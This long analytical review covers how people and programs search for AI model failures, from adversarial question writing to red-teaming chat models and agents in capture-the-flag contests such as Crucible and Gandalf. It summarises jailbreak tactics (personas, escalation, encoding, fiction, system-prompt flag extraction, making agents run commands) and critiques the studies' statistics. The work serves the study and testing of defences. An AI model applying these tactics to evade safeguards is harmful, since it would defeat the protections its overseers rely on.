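For generative models, the suggestion can be a whole new attack. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface in which the attacker describes a persona, such as a journalist or a product designer, and a language model rewrites existing adversarial prompts as that person might have written them. The attacker can edit the results, ask for ideas on how to continue, or go back and change the persona.

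Eleven people who test generative AI for a living tried the interface. They spent about 10 minutes rewriting prompts by hand, 10 minutes with a tool that offers fixed categories of risk and attack, and 30 minutes with personas. Everyone followed this order, so they had already practised for 20 minutes and seen a list of attack styles before they used the personas.

Participants who made more edits to the suggested prompts had more successful attacks (*r* = 0.79, 95% interval 0.35 to 0.94). Participants who wrote more personas had fewer successes (*r* = −0.68, 95% interval −0.91 to −0.14). One participant wrote 4 personas, made 9 further edits and had 4 successes. Another wrote more personas than anyone else, made 3 further edits and had no successes. Deng and colleagues conclude that further editing appears more productive, though they describe their numerical results as hypotheses for later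 studies to confirm.

The advice may be right, but there are several other ways to get these correlations:

- **More edits mean more chances.** Suppose every edited prompt has a 30% chance of working. Someone who makes 9 edits can expect 2.7 successes, and someone who makes 3 can expect 0.9, although neither is using a better strategy. The second person would have no success at all about a third of the time.
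- **Success may affect editing.** People keep working on a prompt when the model's replies look promising. When nothing works, they are more likely to give up and start again with a new persona. Writing many personas would then be a result of failure, not its cause.
- **The two activities compete for time.** In a 30-minute session, someone who writes more personas has less time to edit. The two correlations may therefore reflect a single pattern and not two separate pieces of evidence.
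- **Skill could explain both.** An experienced attacker may see more ways to improve a prompt and also choose better ones.

The estimates are also probably too high, because Deng and colleagues had few participants and report only the relationship that held up in their data. Correlations selected this way tend to shrink when someone repeats the study. Their account isn't entirely consistent either, since they say the participant with no successes edited a suggested prompt and made the model comply. To find out whether editing helps, an experimenter would have to randomly assign some attackers to develop one persona and others to write several, then compare their successes per hour.

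According to the interviews, participants seldom followed the suggestions exactly. Several took the idea behind a suggestion and applied it to a different situation, and one compared the process to brainstorming ideas for cocktails. Some said they found suggestions most useful when they had been repeating themselves. All the participants were surprised by some of the prompts the tool made from their own personas, and said they would not have thought of them.

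### Do suggestions narrow the search?

Suggestions can help people who are stuck, but they can also lead everyone to try similar inputs. Ziegler and colleagues' menu lists the word that lowers the score most first, which favours small improvements to the current text over a fresh start. AdaTest's language model writes more tests like those the user has accepted. Rastogi and colleagues also warn that its suggestions probably lack variety, because language models don't represent the diversity of the real world well. Bartolo and colleagues' most productive assistants learned from questions that earlier attackers had written, so they may steer people towards known weaknesses.

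For individual attackers, though, the evidence mostly suggests that tools widen the range of inputs they try. People who don't have to write every test themselves have more time to try variations. One bilingual user looked for mistakes in how a translation system handles gender. Without AdaTest, this user combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about family members and jobs, and found 4 failures. With AdaTest, the user found 32 failures in the same amount of time, involving 30 subjects and 27 predicates. The experts in the larger experiment also tried a wider range of sentences with AdaTest than with CheckList.

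A tool that suggests attacks can lead each attacker to try more things while the group as a whole tries fewer. Suppose ten people without the tool each find 3 kinds of failure, with no overlap, for a total of 30. With the tool, each finds 6 kinds, but all from the same set of 10, so the group finds at most 10.

None of these experiments compared the variety of failures that a whole group found with and without suggestions. AdaTest++ users created 27 topics of their own, of which only 2 overlapped, which suggests that the tool did not make them all do the same thing. But only three people worked on each model, and topic names don't show exactly what the tests contain. Bartolo and colleagues found that models trained on assisted questions did worse on questions from other sources. This may be partly because the assisted questions were more alike, but they could also have differed in other ways,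 such as difficulty.

Personas have a similar problem. In tests without human attackers, Deng and colleagues found that giving the tool one fixed persona, a "historical revisionist", raised the average attack success rate from 15% to 26% but made the prompts slightly more alike. When the tool instead generated new expert personas during the tests, the success rate was 22% and the prompts were slightly more varied than without personas. Even varied personas may share a point of view. One practitioner noticed that most of the rewritten prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group, not like its members. Ribeiro and Lundberg found the same weakness when people wrote political statements for the other side.

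The timing of suggestions may also matter. The practitioners who tested the question-answering system with AdaTest++ began mostly with ideas from their own lives. One saw a child's maths textbook and started asking arithmetic questions, and another asked about restaurants in Seattle. The practitioners relied more on the tool's suggestions as the session went on. If the suggestions had been on the screen from the start, they might not have thought of some of those first ideas. An organiser could hold suggestions back for the first few minutes, though testing would then start more slowly.

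## Writing new examples by guessing the model's weaknesses

An attacker who writes an example from scratch has no existing text to edit or suggestions to accept, so they need to guess what the model can't do. They write an input that should expose that weakness, read the model's answer, and then keep, change or drop the guess.

In *longhorns at DADC 2022*, Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) describe this cycle in a contest to fool a question-answering model. As in *Beat the AI*, the model had to select its answer from a short passage. The team gave it a passage about Stephen Austin, who colonised Texas, and asked about the 1997 Golden Globe for best actor. The model confidently answered "Stephen Austin". This answer could not count as a success because the passage contained no correct one, but it suggested that the model falls back on a prominent name of the type the question requires.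 The natural next test is a passage that mentions many people, with a question about a minor one. Such questions were among the team's most successful.

One answer is rarely enough to tell whether a guess about a model's weakness is right. Suppose the model fails on 60% of the targeted questions if the guess is right and 20% if it is wrong, and the attacker thinks both are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a failure raises the probability that the guess is right to 75%, and a correct answer from the model lowers it to 33%. An attacker who dropped every guess after one correct answer would discard 40% of the correct guesses.

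A failure can also have several causes. In another passage, a radio show moved to a new theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on 13 June 1936. Kovatchev and colleagues asked where the show was on 13 June 1935, and the model wrongly chose the Dixie Tabernacle. They think it recognised part of the date. Asking about 20 May 1935 would test that explanation. If the model still failed, it probably couldn't place a date between two others.

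### Two teams against the same model

The contest was part of the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection in 2022. Each team submitted 100 questions through Dynabench and could skip any passage it thought unpromising. The target model, which stayed the same throughout, was the strongest of its time and came from research on training with synthetic adversarial questions.

Kovatchev and colleagues, who work in linguistics and computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, began with a long list of things that might be difficult for the model. It covered the meanings of words, sentence structure, negation, other people's beliefs, several types of reasoning, and distracting details. In pilot experiments they measured how often each idea worked on a small sample and how many passages allowed it. They used seven strategies in their official entry:

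| Strategy | What the question requires | How often a passage allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Distractors | Ignoring a detail that resembles the question but leads to a wrong answer | Often |
| Garden-path sentences | Rereading a question whose ending changes its apparent meaning | Fairly often, but the model handled many of them |
| Numerical reasoning | Comparing or calculating numbers | Less often than garden-path sentences |
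| Temporal reasoning | Working out what was true at a particular time | Rarely, but with great success |
| Coreference | Working out whom a word such as "their" refers to | Rarely |
| Lists | Giving a complete list, or only the members that meet a condition | Rarely |
| Common sense | Applying everyday knowledge or a pattern to a new case | Not stated |

The number of failures a strategy finds depends on how often it works and how often it can be used. A strategy that succeeds 80% of the time but suits one passage in ten gives 8 model failures per 100 passages, while one that succeeds 50% of the time and suits six in ten gives 30.

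The team reported a model error rate of 62%, which put it first in the contest, but the organisers' experts had not yet validated the questions. Kovatchev and colleagues don't give a success rate for each strategy. They say only that a few of them could consistently fool the model more than half the time.

The other team had three members with postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) report fooling the model on 45 of their 100 questions before validation. They recommend trying out ideas in dry trials before any attempt counts, and keeping a list of what has worked. Their own list included asking about causes and effects, asking as a five-year-old would, and asking questions that require the whole paragraph to answer. The model was good at finding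 names and dates, but questions that asked for both "what" and "why" often fooled it.

The figure of 45 depends on who judges whether the model failed. Dynabench's software counted 47 successes, but the team attributed two of them to its own mistakes in marking the answers. The team also thought the model had failed on ten questions that the software scored as correct, which would bring the total to 55. In one, the right answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", and the model gave only the title of the first film. All four words of that title appear in the seven-word answer, so the F1 score is about 73%, well above the 40% threshold.

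The results varied widely by topic:

| Topic | Fooled the model | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 4 | 4 |
| Literature | 5 | 7 |
| Music | 5 | 9 |
| Technology | 2 | 4 |
| TV and films | 9 | 20 |
| History | 6 | 16 |
| Video games | 5 | 14 |
| Sports | 8 | 23 |
| Comics | 1 | 3 |

The team suggests that it did better on topics its members knew. That's plausible, but four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from 40% to 100%, and eight out of 23 with a rate from about 16% to 57%. A chi-squared test on the whole table gives a *p*-value of about 0.3, so differences this large would be common even if topic had no effect. The team also didn't record which passages it skipped, and it may have skipped more in some topics than in others.

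A member working alone needed about 26 minutes per success, or 2.3 successes an hour. Two people took about 23 minutes and three took about 25, so adding people saved little time. Per hour of each person's work, pairs had about 1.3 successes and groups of three had 0.8. Confidence that each question would fool the model was only weakly to moderately correlated between members, and they suspect that disagreements slowed them down. Kovatchev and colleagues had the impression that larger groups wrote more successful questions, but they don't report how many hours each person spent. Neither team assigned people to groups at random.

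These rates also give context for the teams' high success. Against a similar model, the crowdworkers in *Models in the Loop* produced 0.7 confirmed failures an hour without help and 5.4 with the best suggestion tool. The experts working alone were therefore about three times as productive as unaided crowdworkers, but less than half as productive as those with the best tool. The experts' rate includes questions that nobody had yet checked, so their rate of confirmed failures could be lower.

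### What practice seems to do

When Romero Diaz and colleagues worked alone, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from 0% in the first session to 44%, 50% and 61% in later ones. This is weak evidence of learning, because the analysis counted only 43 questions from the solo sessions. If the sessions were of equal size, the rise from 44% to 61% amounts to about two more successes. Pairs showed no clear trend, starting at 57% and ending at 62%, and the share for groups of three fell from 50% to 33%. Kovatchev and colleagues say that they became faster but give no times.

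Attackers can learn about the scoring as well as the model. Romero Diaz and colleagues noticed that the model often gave incomplete answers, so they began asking for a "full" answer. When they asked for the full location of a television show's plot, they counted "South Pacific Ocean" as a failure because the passage mentioned a mysterious island there. It is debatable whether that is a weakness in the model or a demanding reading of the question.

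Neither team went on to attack an unfamiliar model, so we can't tell whether they had become better attackers in general or had only learned about the model they practised on. An experiment could test this by giving practised and new attackers the same passages, in random order, with a model that neither group had seen.

### How the questions change with the model

Bartolo and colleagues show on a larger scale how attackers adapt. For *Beat the AI*, crowdworkers wrote 12,000 questions against each of three models. The paper compares these questions with SQuAD, a standard set that crowdworkers wrote without trying to fool a model.

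| | No model (SQuAD) | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often workers beat the model | | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Average minutes per task of up to five questions | | 9.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Longest run of words shared by question and passage | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Average words in the answer | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| F1 score of other people who answered | | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

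The wording that questions share with the passage falls most between having no model and having the weakest one. Bartolo and colleagues also labelled 100 questions from each set by what a reader has to do to answer them. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, compared with 8% of those written against BiDAF. Some of the change may come from the interface's instruction to workers to avoid words from the passage.

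Against stronger models, workers wrote more questions that required outside knowledge or several steps of inference. They also dropped approaches that no longer worked. Comparisons made up 11 of the 100 questions written against BiDAF but only 1 against BERT and 3 against RoBERTa, and separate tests suggest that BiDAF was the worst of the three at comparisons. Nobody had told the workers about this weakness, so they probably found it by trial and error.

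The last row of the table shows that questions that were harder for the model were also harder for people. Its F1 scores compare one randomly chosen person's answers with the writer's, using only questions that passed validation. Even among these questions, people scored almost five points lower on those written against RoBERTa than on those written against BiDAF.

Some guesses were right about only one copy of a model. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. By design, the original copies had answered none of the collected questions exactly right. The retrained copies of RoBERTa answered 16% of the test questions exactly right, and those of BERT answered 19%. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several copies at once, so that attackers have to find weaknesses that the copies share.

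### Starting from a supplied sentence

People who write examples from scratch also tend to repeat themselves. Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed this in *DynaSent*, where crowdworkers wrote sentences to fool a version of RoBERTa that labelled text as positive, negative or neutral. Many workers found they could fool the model by attributing an opinion to someone else and then denying it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". Dozens of sentences used this trick, and some workers had tricks of their own that they reused many times. Repeating a trick makes sense for workers, who are paid the same for each success, but the repeats add little for the organiser.

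Potts and colleagues compared this with a version that gave workers a sentence from a Yelp review, which they could edit. The instructions gave the example of changing "The team did a great job" to "The host did a great job of making me feel unwanted". Workers either made small changes or wrote something mostly new, and very few ignored the supplied sentence completely. Their sentences were longer and used a wider vocabulary than those written from scratch, and were closer to ordinary reviews in both respects.

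After small pilots, Potts and colleagues used only the version that supplied starting sentences. They don't report the success rate for each version, so their evidence supports the claim that starting sentences add variety, but not that they produce more failures per hour. In *Challenge AI's Mind*, workers given a starting sentence and coloured words were faster than workers given neither, and about equally successful.

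Workers in the full collection had up to ten attempts per task and earned $0.30, plus another $0.30 for each confirmed success. On average, they claimed a success after about two attempts, but only about 19% of the examples fooled the model. Some workers ran out of attempts, and others misunderstood the aim and submitted sentences that the model had handled correctly. Workers often mixed praise and complaint, a combination the model had no label for. In the training data, 18% of the sentences had a majority label of "mixed", and another 12% had no majority label.

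### Hard for models or hard for everyone

Large language models can answer far more questions than the question-answering models in these experiments. Trivia writers therefore need harder questions to fool them, and one way to make a question harder is to make it vague. Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024), in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, collected 399 questions in a 2023 competition whose interface showed writers the evidence the models used. One question asked for a film about one of the "most popular" video-game icons, but people can disagree about which icons qualify. Of the questions from trivia experts, 57% were acceptable, compared with 38% of those from college students. The experts already knew how to write fair questions for human players, and this seems to have helped them write questions for models too.

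The live models were T5 and DistilBERT, which were quick enough to answer while people typed but weak by 2023 standards. Writers learned only after finishing whether they had also fooled ChatGPT, which was too slow for the interface. The competition therefore doesn't show how well people can search when they get immediate feedback from a strong model.

Eight human teams and four systems, including ChatGPT, then tried to answer 184 edited questions. No system could answer 163 of them (89%), and no human team could answer 73 of those 163. At least one human team could answer the remaining 90, which are just under half of the total. The 73 that nobody answered may be fair but very difficult, or they may be flawed, and we can't tell which from the number of correct answers.

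*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* introduces a score called AdvScore to measure this difference. It uses what seems to be the same collection, cut to 182 questions and named AdvQA, although the two accounts differ on how many people wrote it. The score is based on item response theory, which test designers use to estimate people's skill and questions' difficulty together. The probability that someone answers a question correctly is

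*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

Here β is the person's or model's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is the question's discriminability, or how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises with skill. When β and θ are equal, that probability is 50%. When γ is close to zero, skilled and unskilled answerers do about equally well, as one would expect with an ambiguous question.

The calculation then has four steps:

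1. Take the people whose skill is above the human average, and use their average skill to estimate their probability of a correct answer. Do the same for the models. The human probability minus the model probability is the margin, μ.
2. Take the most skilled people, at least one standard deviation above the average, and calculate how much their estimated probabilities differ from one another. The average deviation is the disagreement, δ.
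3. Calculate κ, which turns discriminability into a number between 0 and 1. The published definition uses an integral, but for this model the integral equals γ, so κ = 1 − e^(−γ).
4. Combine the three:

AdvScore = μ ÷ (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

A positive score means skilled people have the advantage, and the highest possible score is just under 2. A dataset's score is the average of its questions' scores. For AdvQA, the average margin is 0.17, the disagreement is 0.08 and κ is 0.93, so the formula gives 0.17 ÷ 1.08 × 1.93, or about 0.30. The published score is 0.31, and the difference comes from rounding and from averaging question by question.

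| Dataset | Margin (μ) | Disagreement (δ) | κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA (trivia questions from 2023) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe (the quiz questions that Wallace and colleagues collected) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 (statements to fact-check) | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle (two-step general-knowledge questions) | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

AdvQA had an advantage in this comparison because its writers competed for prizes of up to $500 that depended on AdvScore. Experts had also edited the questions and removed flawed ones.

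The penalty for disagreement is meant to catch ambiguous questions, but the formula as written barely penalizes them. An ambiguous question has a γ close to zero, which gives every expert a probability close to 50%, so the estimated disagreement is almost zero too. The question's score stays low because the margin also shrinks towards zero. The four datasets follow this pattern, with the least disagreement in the one with the lowest κ.

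The formula is also unreliable for single questions. Each answerer has one skill level for the whole dataset, and γ is always positive, so the group with the higher average skill must have the higher estimated probability of answering every question correctly. One Bamboogle question asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. People answered it correctly 45% of the time and models 17%, yet its AdvScore is −0.365 because models were more skilled across the dataset. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* presents such cases as an advantage over raw success rates. I think they are a disadvantage, because an organiser who used the score to select questions could discard some that expose real weaknesses.

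For whole datasets, the score can show when old questions stop being useful. TrickMe had the highest score with the models of 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. Bamboogle and FM2 have had negative scores since 2022, and AdvQA's score fell least. The newest of the ten models date from 2024, so these figures can't show whether AdvQA is still harder for models than for skilled people. Updating them would take fairly little work, since the human answers already exist and only the models would need testing again.

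## Repeated attempts against chat models

A trivia writer may spend several minutes on a question before sending it to a model. An attempt against a chat model can be a single sentence, and the reply arrives within seconds, so trying something else after a failure takes almost no time or effort.

Users of Crucible, a free website run by the security company Dreadnode, attack language models in "capture the flag" challenges, where they usually have to obtain a secret string called a flag. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. In some challenges, the model's system prompt contained the flag and an instruction not to reveal it. In others, users had to make the model write an exact phrase or show them a hidden database table. The website checked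 each solution automatically.

Many of the targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, which are now very old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. The logs are still useful for studying how people search.

### Few attempts succeed, but many attackers do

Only 4,214 attempts (1.97%) succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. That is 3,233 of 6,627 pairings of a user with a challenge, with an average of 32 attempts per pairing. There were more successful attempts than solved pairings because some users succeeded more than once on the same challenge.

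Success rates varied widely between challenges, from 28.14% of attempts on the easiest to 0.03% on the hardest, called brig1. In brig1, users had to make an agent run system commands that would expose protected information. It received 55,201 attempts, about a quarter of the total, and 14 of its 311 users solved it. Without brig1, the overall success rate would be about 2.6%.

Another 41.1% of users never solved a challenge. Many of them may have stopped early, since the median user made only 18 attempts across all challenges. With a 2% chance of success each time, someone who makes 18 attempts has about a 70% chance of failing every time.

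Attackers could learn from failed attempts. In a challenge called popcorn, the model could query a database of films, and in one refusal it said that the film table had no column with the name the attacker had used. In the "squeeze" challenges, a limit on reply length kept the model from printing the whole flag, so an attacker who saw part of it knew that the remaining problem was length. Replies could also be misleading. In one popcorn session, the model responded to the attempt that finally worked by first refusing and then listing the hidden table, so a program that searched replies for refusals would have recorded a failure.

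### Persistence and learning

A 2% success rate per attempt and a 49% success rate in the end might suggest that people learn from the replies. But attackers who learned nothing could produce the same figures. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 2% and *n* = 35, this is 1 − 0.98^35, or about 0.51, so someone who sent 35 messages without reading any of the replies would succeed at least once about half the time. Even sending the same message again can work, since the replies vary.

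The time people spent doesn't settle the question either. Mulla and colleagues report that users who solved challenges spent a median of 22 minutes, compared with 42 minutes for unsolved ones. They suggest that the successful users found effective strategies sooner, but the gap could also arise because people stop when they succeed. Suppose everyone has the same 2% chance per attempt and gives up after 100 failures. About 87% of people will succeed, after an average of 35 attempts, and the rest will make 100, with only luck separating the two groups.

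We also can't tell much from how users did on later challenges. Crucible has a series of six in which the model guards a flag with increasingly complex protection. Of the 394 users who tried the first, 73% solved it, compared with 45% of the 122 who tried the sixth. Those who continued may have improved a great deal, but the challenges became harder, and the least successful users had probably left.

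Mulla and colleagues don't graph the success rate by attempt number, and such a graph could mislead readers about whether attackers improve. Suppose 100 attackers face an easy challenge, with a 20% chance of success per attempt, and 100 face a hard one, with a 1% chance. On the first attempt, 10.5% succeed. By the tenth, most people with the easy challenge have solved it and left, so the success rate among those who remain is 3.4%, even though nobody has become worse at the task. In real data, this effect could completely hide an improvement.

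A better analysis would compare early and late attempts by the same person on the same challenge, including people who gave up. Crucible logs every message, so researchers could resend each one to the original model many times and measure how often it works. If people learned, their later messages should work more often than their earlier ones. The analysis should leave out the message that solved the challenge. People stop once a message works, so including it would make later messages look better even if nobody had learned. Some of the original models may no longer be available, so this is best done soon after a competition.

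Such a test could show that the messages improved, but not that the replies helped, because people might think of better ideas over time without using the replies. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varied what attackers see.

If attacks succeed mostly because people make many attempts, an organiser who pays for attacks can replace many people with a cheap program. If success comes from interpreting the model's replies, the organiser should pay for skilled attackers and give them time to think.

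### Time between attempts

Users who worked by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes from first attempt to solution, including breaks. This can't be the same measure as the 22 minutes above, since more than nine in ten solutions were manual, and Mulla and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their average times for individual challenges are also hard to use. The table gives them in hours, which would mean the average automated solution of brig1 took 313 days, but the first model listed for that challenge had been in use for only 178 days when the data ended.

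Mulla and colleagues found irregular gaps between manual attempts in the logs and interpret them as time spent analysing replies, but they don't report how long the gaps were. They treat a gap of more than five minutes as the end of a session. Manual sessions had 8 attempts on average, and there were about three for each user and challenge, so people often returned after a break. The logs can't show whether they spent the break planning.

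Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a language model, gives a rough idea of how quickly people usually make attempts. According to *Gandalf the Red* (2025), players have submitted over 40 million prompts and password guesses in more than 25 years of combined playing time, or about 20 seconds each, including writing the message and waiting for the reply. The average for prompts alone is probably longer, because password guesses take less time to write.

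### How practitioners describe their search

Logs record what people sent but not why. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* reports interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, including professional security testers, researchers, artists and hobbyists. Interviewers asked them to demonstrate an attack on a shared screen if they were willing. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and the peer-reviewed version appeared in January 2025.

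Most of the attackers didn't begin with a plan. One described "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. Others relied on intuition from earlier attacks about which technique would work. Apart from the professionals, most estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. They had no clear rule for when to stop and decided for themselves when the output was good enough.

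The interviewers grouped the tactics into five categories:

- **Language:** changing the form of the request, for example by encoding it.
- **Rhetoric:** using forms of persuasion that might work on a person.
- **Possible worlds:** describing an environment with different rules.
- **Fiction:** using a genre, story or role.
- **Stratagems:** exploiting knowledge of how the model or its interface works.

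Some of these tactics require close attention to the replies. Attackers who escalate start with a harmless request and ask for slightly more each time, so they need to notice how far the model has gone along with them. One participant looked for problems in an output and worked backwards to the prompt changes that would fix them.

Other tactics relied on persistence. Some attackers regenerated the reply to the same prompt, or raised the "temperature", a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. Some started a new conversation when the model kept returning to an unwanted idea. One participant knew people who generated many replies to one prompt and, if 12 out of 100 were toxic, called the model 12% toxic. That figure measures only one prompt, which the attacker may have chosen because it had already worked. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, a contest at the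 hacker convention DEF CON addressed lucky replies by requiring participants to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

At least one interviewee searched much more systematically. They listed 10 to 20 approaches and a set of sensitive attributes, such as race, gender and age, and tested the combinations to see where the model failed most. A program could easily do most of this work.

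Most participants did not keep an organised record of their prompts or the model's replies, though many thought they should. Without a record, it's hard to know how many failures preceded a success, or whether a favourite tactic works better than the others. Developers were also blocking tactics from week to week, so attackers' intuitions could go out of date quickly.

Participants also borrowed heavily from one another. Someone's first attempt could be based on a prompt that others had refined over hundreds of attempts, so a log of that person's messages alone would make the search look much shorter than it was.

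One professional could not think of a model that their team had failed to break, whereas two in five Crucible users solved nothing. This contrast is partly because the interviewers began with the most active participants in online discussions of these attacks and asked them to suggest others. This method was unlikely to include people who had tried a few prompts, failed and lost interest.

### Are programs better than people?

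Crucible users could write their own programs to send messages, and the website gave them example code. Mulla and colleagues report that users solved 69.5% of cases when they used automation and 47.6% when they worked only by hand. This difference is not good evidence that a program would help a typical user.

Nobody recorded which users were running programs, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer it from the logs:

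1. Simple rules labelled the clearest sessions. More than 1,000 attempts, or more than 40 within a minute, meant that a session was automated. Ten or fewer attempts meant that it was manual.
2. A classifier learned from these labels and from 159 sessions that researchers had checked by hand. It then estimated how likely other sessions were to be automated, and the number of attempts was its most important clue.
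3. Two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, examined the sessions that the classifier considered suspicious. A session counted as automated if either model said it was.

This process identified 868 of 19,823 sessions as automated. GPT-4o alone had flagged 881, so the final step can't have worked exactly as described. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated, but they don't report how often the labels were right. They argue that the consistent difference in success supports their labels, but this is weak evidence because the labels depend partly on how many attempts people made, and more attempts also raise the chance of success.

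The rules count casual visitors as manual, so someone who tries three messages and leaves is a manual failure. They may also count a very persistent person who types quickly as automated. Manual solutions look fast under these rules because anyone who solves a challenge in a session of ten or fewer attempts will usually count as manual.

Automated sessions were certainly longer, but the published average of 472.5 attempts must be wrong if it covers all of them. At that average, 868 sessions would contain about 410,000 attempts, almost twice the number in the whole dataset. If the average of 8 attempts per manual session is right, automated sessions had about 72 attempts each. On that assumption, manual search produced roughly one solution per 50 attempts, and automated search at most one per 260. So the programs seem to have succeeded more often because they made many more attempts, even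 though each attempt was less likely to work.

In 347 cases, or 5.2%, the user had at least one automated session. Mulla and colleagues describe this as 5.2% of users, but it matches the share of cases. Users solved 76.9% of the 160 cases in which every session was automated, and 63.1% of the 187 cases that combined automated and manual sessions. The 69.5% success rate for automation covers both groups, so it counts a mixed case as an automated success even if the user found the answer by hand.

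Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with ideas and use programs to test variations on them, but the mixed cases did worse than the purely automated ones. People may have started to mix methods only after getting stuck, so this result doesn't refute the advice. The logs contain the order of the sessions, so an analysis of what people did just before they switched could test this explanation.

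#### Who chooses to automate

Users chose whether to write a program. Mulla and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to automate hard challenges, which would make automation look less effective than it is. Their figures for individual challenges don't support this as a general explanation. If the users who automated had solved each challenge as often as the manual users did, they would have solved about 48% of their cases, almost exactly the overall manual rate. The challenges they automated therefore seem to have been about as hard as average on the whole.

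Differences between users are a more likely cause of the gap. Someone who writes a program to solve a puzzle can code, understands the task and doesn't want to give up, so that person might also have done better than average by hand. CSET describes a related contest in which competitors could use either Crucible's web page or a more technical tool called Inspect. The web page was the easiest way to take part, but automatic testing gave those who used Inspect a "huge boost".

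*The Attacker Moves Second* points out that open competitions attract many beginners and people who submit the same attack repeatedly, so the average human attacker may be a poor guide to what a skilled one can do. A fair test would randomly give half the users a ready-made program and compare the two groups over the same number of hours.

The results for individual challenges vary widely:

| Challenge | What the user had to do | Users | Used automation | Solved manually | Solved with automation |
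|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| puppeteer2 | Make the model write a target phrase | 358 | 2% | 95% | 100% |
| whatistheflag | Obtain a flag from the system prompt | 394 | 5% | 71% | 100% |
| extractor | Extract protected knowledge | 831 | 2% | 33% | 27% |
| librarian | Reach protected contents of a database | 82 | 5% | 41% | 25% |
| deeptweak | Make the output meet exact criteria | 33 | 48% | 0% | 56% |
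| popcorn | Reach a hidden database table | 26 | 85% | 0% | 50% |
| brig1 | Make an agent run system commands | 311 | 5% | 4% | 6% |

Automation appears most useful in deeptweak and popcorn, where nobody succeeded by hand alone. But only about four people tried popcorn without automation, so that evidence is weak. The evidence for manual search in librarian is equally weak, because only about four people used automation there and one of them succeeded.

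#### When manual search was faster

Users who solved a challenge took a median of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues say that manual work was 5.2 times as fast, but these two figures give a ratio of 7.7. The difference is mostly because people don't write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes.

Comparing times within one challenge reduces but doesn't remove this problem. In the fourth challenge of the flag series, manual solutions took a median of 3.9 minutes and automated ones 25.8. In the first challenge, one person succeeded on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a game. An automated session on popcorn made 613 failed attempts before one worked. Mulla and colleagues think a person would have abandoned that approach after a few dozen failures.

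They conclude that programs are better at systematic search and people at creative leaps, but their own times don't fit this neatly. Manual users were about 13 minutes faster on the challenges labelled "systematic exploration", and automated users were about 12 minutes faster on those that connected the model to another system, such as a database. They also give a manual time of 167 minutes for the popcorn challenge, although their table shows no manual solutions for it. That time may come from manual sessions in mixed cases.

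All the authors worked for Dreadnode, which has a commercial interest in automated red teaming. Dreadnode's *Run your first AI red-teaming campaign* describes an agent that selects an attack, can run many variations of it and scores the responses. This commercial interest is a reason to look carefully at the paper's recommendations and its description of automation as an "untapped opportunity". But at least one choice went against that interest, because including the mixed cases lowered the success rate for automation from 76.9% to 69.5%.

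Automated attackers have also improved since the Crucible data ended, so a Crucible user's program from 2024 is a poor guide to what automation can do now. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that in recent research, autonomous agents solved most of the black-box challenges and did so more efficiently than human operators.

### What expert search costs

The seven experts in *Render Before Reading* found 386 successful attacks in 144 hours, or one every 22 minutes. The work cost about $139 an hour, or about $52 per successful attack. Each submission took about three minutes and cost about $7, and roughly one in 7.5 succeeded. The pace was much slower than in Gandalf, perhaps because the experts had more to read after each attempt, including the record of which tools the agent had used.

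The experts attacked four models on 42 combinations of a banking task and a harmful goal. A success needed only one of the models to fail, with the attack delivered either as text or, under the defence being tested, as an image, so the result doesn't mean that the experts could break any model they chose for $52. Delivered as text, their successful strategies together broke Claude Haiku 4.5 on 41 of the 42 combinations, but Claude Opus 4.7 on only 6. The experimenters had also told Haiku to act without asking for clarification. With its default instructions, Haiku often put off unclear financial requests, and none of the attacks on it in the reported trials succeeded.

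Public competitions can look much cheaper. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes in the agent challenge held that March and April, with $171,800 in prizes. That is one success in 29 attempts, and less than $3 in prize money per success. But the prize money doesn't cover the cost of running the competition or pay everyone for their time. The targets were also older models, and participants could find the same weakness many times.

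The 2026 study also shows what automated attackers added to the experts' work. One program learned to write short additions to a fixed attack, and another used a language model to propose and refine whole attacks. The experimenters then ran everything that the people and programs had found against every model:

| Target model | Broken by the experts' attacks | Broken after adding the programs' attacks |
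|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
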